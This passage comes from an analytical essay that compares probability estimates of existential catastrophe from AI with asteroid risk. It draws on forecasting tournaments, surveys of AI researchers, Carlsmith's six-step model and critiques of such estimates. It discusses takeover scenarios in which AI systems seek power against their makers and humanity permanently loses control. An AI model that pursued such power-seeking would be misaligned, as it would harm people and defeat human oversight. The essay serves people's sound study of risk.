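| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
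| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters considered extinction from natural causes other than disease roughly a tenth as likely as extinction from nuclear war and about a hundredth as likely as extinction from AI. Ord also ranked AI above natural dangers, but his figures make it a thousand times as likely as all of them combined.

The estimates behind these medians vary widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. The top quarter of superforecasters put it at 1 percent or more, while the bottom quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on a graph.

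Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. One superforecaster recalled that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of them might have answered differently a year later.

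The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

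According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of each answer therefore reflects a person's general pessimism or how they use small numbers. This is a reason to trust the ratio between two estimates from the same person more than either estimate alone, because a habit of answering too high would partly cancel out in the ratio.

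The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 percent. When it gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. This 750,000-fold drop is larger than the gap between Ord's estimates for AI and asteroids. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, most of whom had already considered the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but nobody ran the same test on either group. The participants had also read a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent, and this may have pulled their answers towards that figure.

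By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* the institute gives the example of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, but it happened. Underestimating AI's abilities is a reason to raise the estimated probability of the early steps of the runaway scenario, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a capable machine would turn against people.

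In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical, to find the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. The best one would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap. By contrast, a few nights of telescope observations can settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth, as they did for 2024 YR4.

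### AI researchers and the RAND assessment

Surveys of AI researchers have more respondents but require less work from each. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Their median estimate was a 5 percent probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

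Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome occurring specifically because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. The wording apparently made loss of control easier to imagine, an example of the bias towards good stories that Bostrom warned about in 2002. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been more concerned about AI than the rest.

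The figures have not clearly risen or fallen over the years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 percent on average. This is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the 5 percent figure. The means in the 2023 survey were between 14 and 19 percent.

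RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared the dangers without giving a probability for AI. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which followed from a law Congress passed in 2022, covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and supervolcanoes, and showed them as overlapping ovals on one chart. According to RAND's caption, reproduced with the chart in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the position and size of the ovals are qualitative, so the chart can't be used to calculate a ratio between the AI and asteroid risks. RAND could have given a number for impacts, using the same asteroid data as everyone else, so its caution concerns the dangers that lack such data.

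### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. Finney's list from 2000 includes four factual conditions, from researchers producing some kind of AI to that AI wiping out humans. The table shows the combined probability if all four are equally likely.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all four | Multiple of Ord's asteroid figure |
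|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | About 656,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 62,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Finney set no time limit, while Ord's figure is for a century, so the last column applies only if the steps are estimated for the same century. Lowering the estimate for every step ninefold, from 0.9 to 0.1, lowers the answer by a factor of 6,561.

Forgetting that each probability must assume the earlier steps can change the answer a good deal. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that making powerful AI is easy, in which case each of the four steps has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it is hard, and each has a probability of 0.1. Looked at separately, every step then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying gives 6 percent. But the correct answer is

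0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33.

The mistake makes the danger look five times smaller than it is. If the first step happens, AI is probably easy, so the later steps become more likely too. Their correct probabilities are 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 instead of 0.5.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he circulated in 2021 and published in 2022. It covers the period up to 2070 and AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks.

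| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
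| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5 percent. His third step matters most for the extropians' scenario, because they assumed that a machine would be indifferent to people and he treats this as an engineering question. He also does not require nanotechnology or a machine that rewrites itself, so his figure covers more ways for things to go wrong than Finney's list.

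In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10 percent. Modest changes to the steps can produce a large increase in the total, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 percent, for example from 40 to 46 percent, is enough to double the product. Laying out the steps shows where people disagree, but *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers who used the same steps still got different results. Thorstad, the critic of rapid self-improvement, arrived at 0.00002 percent, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, at more than 77 percent.

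Dividing the estimate into steps can also influence the result. People who are unsure of a step tend to choose a probability near 50 percent, and six steps at 60 percent each multiply to 4.7 percent, close to Carlsmith's first result. Erik Jenner, commenting on an attempt to estimate AI risk by surveying people about such steps, suspected that many respondents chose figures near 50 percent because anything else felt overconfident. He added that others did not fully assume the earlier steps had occurred, even when instructed to.

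The same hesitant person would give a very different answer if the list contained conditions for survival rather than disaster. Suppose survival requires researchers to understand their systems, companies to wait until they do, governments to enforce the rules, and nobody to steal a dangerous model. Even odds on each of these four conditions give a 6 percent chance of survival, so the chance of disaster becomes 94 percent instead of 6. The two lists cannot both be right, so anyone using this method should try both and check whether the answers are at all compatible.

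The method of combining people's answers also affects the result. If four people put a risk at 10 percent and a fifth puts it at 0.001 percent, the ordinary average is 8 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, is 1.6 percent, about a fifth as large, because it gives a single very low answer much more weight. Statisticians have arguments for each method.

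### A steady danger and a transition

Ord's two figures cover the same hundred years, but the dangers behave differently over time. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between a state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable, and a step risk, which comes with a particular event. Asteroids are a state risk. At a constant 1 in a million per century, their danger would take about 10.5 million years to add up to the 10 percent that Ord gave AI for a single century. AI is a step risk if the danger is concentrated around the creation of the first superintelligence. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or a friendly superintelligence can protect people from the next one.

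McAleese used Ord's figures to ask whether people should delay superintelligence. A friendly superintelligence could deflect asteroids, so each year of delay leaves people exposed to natural dangers for another year. On Ord's figures, that adds about 0.0001 percent to the risk of catastrophe, or 0.003 percent if nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers are included. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. A year's delay would then reduce the risk from AI by some 300 times as much as it increased the risk from all these other dangers.

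The 1 point is a guess, but the result would hold even if it were a hundred times too high. The risk from other technologies is a stronger objection to delay. McAleese adds Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen dangers from technology, which total about 8 percent for the century, nearly as much as for AI. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent most of that, waiting decades for it would leave a large risk in place. Bostrom gives a similar reason for wanting superintelligence before nanotechnology. Asteroid risk adds almost nothing to either side of the argument.

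The step may also be less distinct than the model assumes. Companies release new systems every few months, and each could be the first to have some dangerous ability, so a safe release would be only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. The danger would then be spread over many steps, and it would be hard to know when the last one had passed.

An estimate of AI risk over a century also combines the chance that people build the machine with the chance that it then does harm, so it changes with expectations about AI progress, while the asteroid estimate does not. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent, or 1 percent if they assumed that AI able to do most human work, or to transform the economy, arrived by 2070. Taken at face value, dividing the first figure by the second gives such AI at most a 22.5 percent chance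 of arriving by then. Group medians need not be consistent in this way, but someone who expects the technology much sooner should use a figure closer to 1 percent.

### People who react to the forecast

Predicting an asteroid's path does not change it, but a forecast of AI disaster may lead AI companies, governments and voters to take precautions that prevent the disaster. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 already assumes that people will put serious effort into avoiding the danger. McAleese thought the figure would be far higher if nobody tried to align AI. Anyone who cites the 1 in 10 as a reason to relax is therefore relying on other people to keep working on the problem.

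A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk lacks the baseline that asteroid risk has. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an impact assuming nobody tries to prevent it, then work out separately how much a deflection mission would help. Without human activity, the risk from AI is zero, because nobody would build it. A baseline in which companies make AI more powerful but no more controllable would be unrealistic, since customers want products that do what they are told. Forecasters can still compare two specified policies, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI. But a single figure with no policy attached is hard to interpret.

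Ord's talk makes a related distinction between lowering a risk by acting and discovering that it was lower all along. Nearly all the fall in estimated asteroid risk since the 1990s comes from discovery. For AI, a lower estimate could mean that researchers had found a working method of control or evidence that the risk was always lower than they thought. Only the first kind of reduction depends on people continuing to use the method.

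### Extinction, "doom" and the nanotechnology route

Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, the tournament's forecasters estimated that of extinction, and the AI researchers estimated that of extinction or permanent disempowerment. In everyday argument, "p(doom)" may mean any of these. In the tournament, the superforecasters thought AI was more than five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, and the experts thought it was four times as likely. Some participants thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of finding them. The runaway machine imagined in the 1990s would not need to look for them if it consumed the land or blocked the sunlight they depended on.

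If half of the AI catastrophes in Ord's estimate would leave people alive but powerless, his figure for extinction from AI would be 1 in 20, and its ratio to his asteroid figure would fall from 100,000 to 50,000. The ratio would fall somewhat less if some impacts also caused collapse without extinction. Either change is small compared with the uncertainty in the AI figure.

The estimate depends more on which routes to disaster it counts. Aird could not tell which ones Ord's AI figure included. It clearly covers a machine that seizes power against its makers' wishes, but Ord also mentioned a slow drift into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, which Aird thought might add a good deal to the total. Ord put nanotechnology in a group of "other" dangers from human activity, along with dystopias and hostile aliens, and estimated the risk from the whole group at 1 in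 50. An AI that used nanotechnology would presumably count under AI, but Ord gave no separate figure for it.

The classic scenario is therefore only one part of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. If a tenth of AI catastrophes involved self-replicating nanotechnology, that route would have a probability of 1 in 100 per century, 10,000 times the asteroid figure. If one in a thousand did, it would still be 100 times as likely as a catastrophic impact. The two would be equally likely only if nanotechnology accounted for one AI catastrophe in 100,000. Only someone who considers assemblers physically impossible, rather than merely difficult, could defend a fraction that low or zero.

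### Whether the AI estimates are usable

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of AI risk such as Ord's should play no part in public policy. They accept that people can assign probabilities to events that have never happened, but they argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and an unsupported estimate cannot provide that justification.

They look for a justification in three places, one of which is past experience. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but forecasters have compared AI with things as different as the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, and neither comparison shows whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very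 low chance of extinction, but only from present technology, whereas people worry about future technology.

A probability estimate can also rest on a theory good enough to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroids the interesting exception among existential risks because the system is purely physical. This somewhat overstates how secure the asteroid figure is, since the number of people who would survive an impact remains a matter of judgement. But the impact rate does set an upper limit on the asteroid risk, and AI risk has no equivalent.

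That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimates of rare events are reliable, and illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same, except that she reports anything below 1 percent as 1 percent, so a one-in-a-million danger becomes 1 in 100. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

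The numbers depend on the choice of questions. If a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 one-in-a-million events, she would expect about three of them to happen. Very probably none would, and if her estimates were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal her error. But nobody can find a few hundred questions that resemble the extinction of humanity by AI, so this test doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic point that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

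They also expect the errors to tend to overstate the risk. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to join forecasting communities where others fear it too. Such a bias is harder to detect in forecasts of AI risk than in election forecasts, where it would become obvious within a few years.

Ranking dangers by estimated probability can exaggerate the top one even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten dangers are equally probable and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 35 times too high on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, because it has the largest upward error. If the typical error is a factor of 1,000, the highest estimate will be about 40,000 times too high. This effect has little influence on the asteroid estimate, whose likely error is small.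 It is a serious reason to lower the AI estimate, though how far depends on how much of that estimate is random error. AI's place at the top of many lists may also reflect real evidence, such as the rapid growth of its abilities.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their own forecasts are uncertain too. Another reader of their essay noted that they oppose restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about AI catastrophes, and it has no better track record than the ones they reject. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This principle is reasonable in most of politics, but it is not evidence about what will happen.

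A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose that a safety programme costs 10 billion dollars and would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the United States counts only its own 330 million people and values preventing each death at 10 million dollars, the programme is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.1 × 330,000,000 × $10,000,000 > $10,000,000,000,

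that is, when *p* is above about 1 in 33,000. Turning the programme down because of its cost implies a belief that the risk is lower than that. The superforecasters' median is more than a hundred times higher. The same sum for asteroids, with Ord's 1 in a million, justifies spending about 330 million dollars to cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, before counting the smaller impacts that a survey would also help to prevent.

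Critics can fairly answer that the calculation still depends on a guess about what the spending would achieve. Engineers can estimate how much a telescope or a deflection mission would reduce the danger from asteroids, but the assumption that 10 billion dollars would remove a tenth of the AI risk is as uncertain as the risk itself, and a badly designed programme might increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn, much like the critics who speak of Pascal's mugging, that such calculations can make even a minute probability seem to justify halting AI development.

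They doubt that officials would interpret the figures correctly in any case. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They think experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their forecast accepted this but wanted the policies also to do good if the risk is high.

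In their 2020 review, Beard, Rowe and Fox compared ten methods of estimating existential risk, from individual opinion to detailed models, on rigour, handling of uncertainty, resources needed and usefulness to policymakers. They took the middle position that researchers should keep producing probabilities but make the reasoning behind them open to inspection. By that standard, Carlsmith's six steps are better than Ord's single figure for AI, because a critic can identify which step is wrong.

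The risk analyst Seth Baum replied to them later in 2020. He found that the easiest methods to use generally gave the poorest results, so better estimates would take more work. He also argued that only some decisions require a probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. In the tournament, for example, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars among efforts to reduce the different risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI, although their medians for extinction from AI differed eightfold. When asked how to divide 50 billion dollars in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first and AI second. Which group was right about the probability therefore mattered for dividing the large sum but not the small one.
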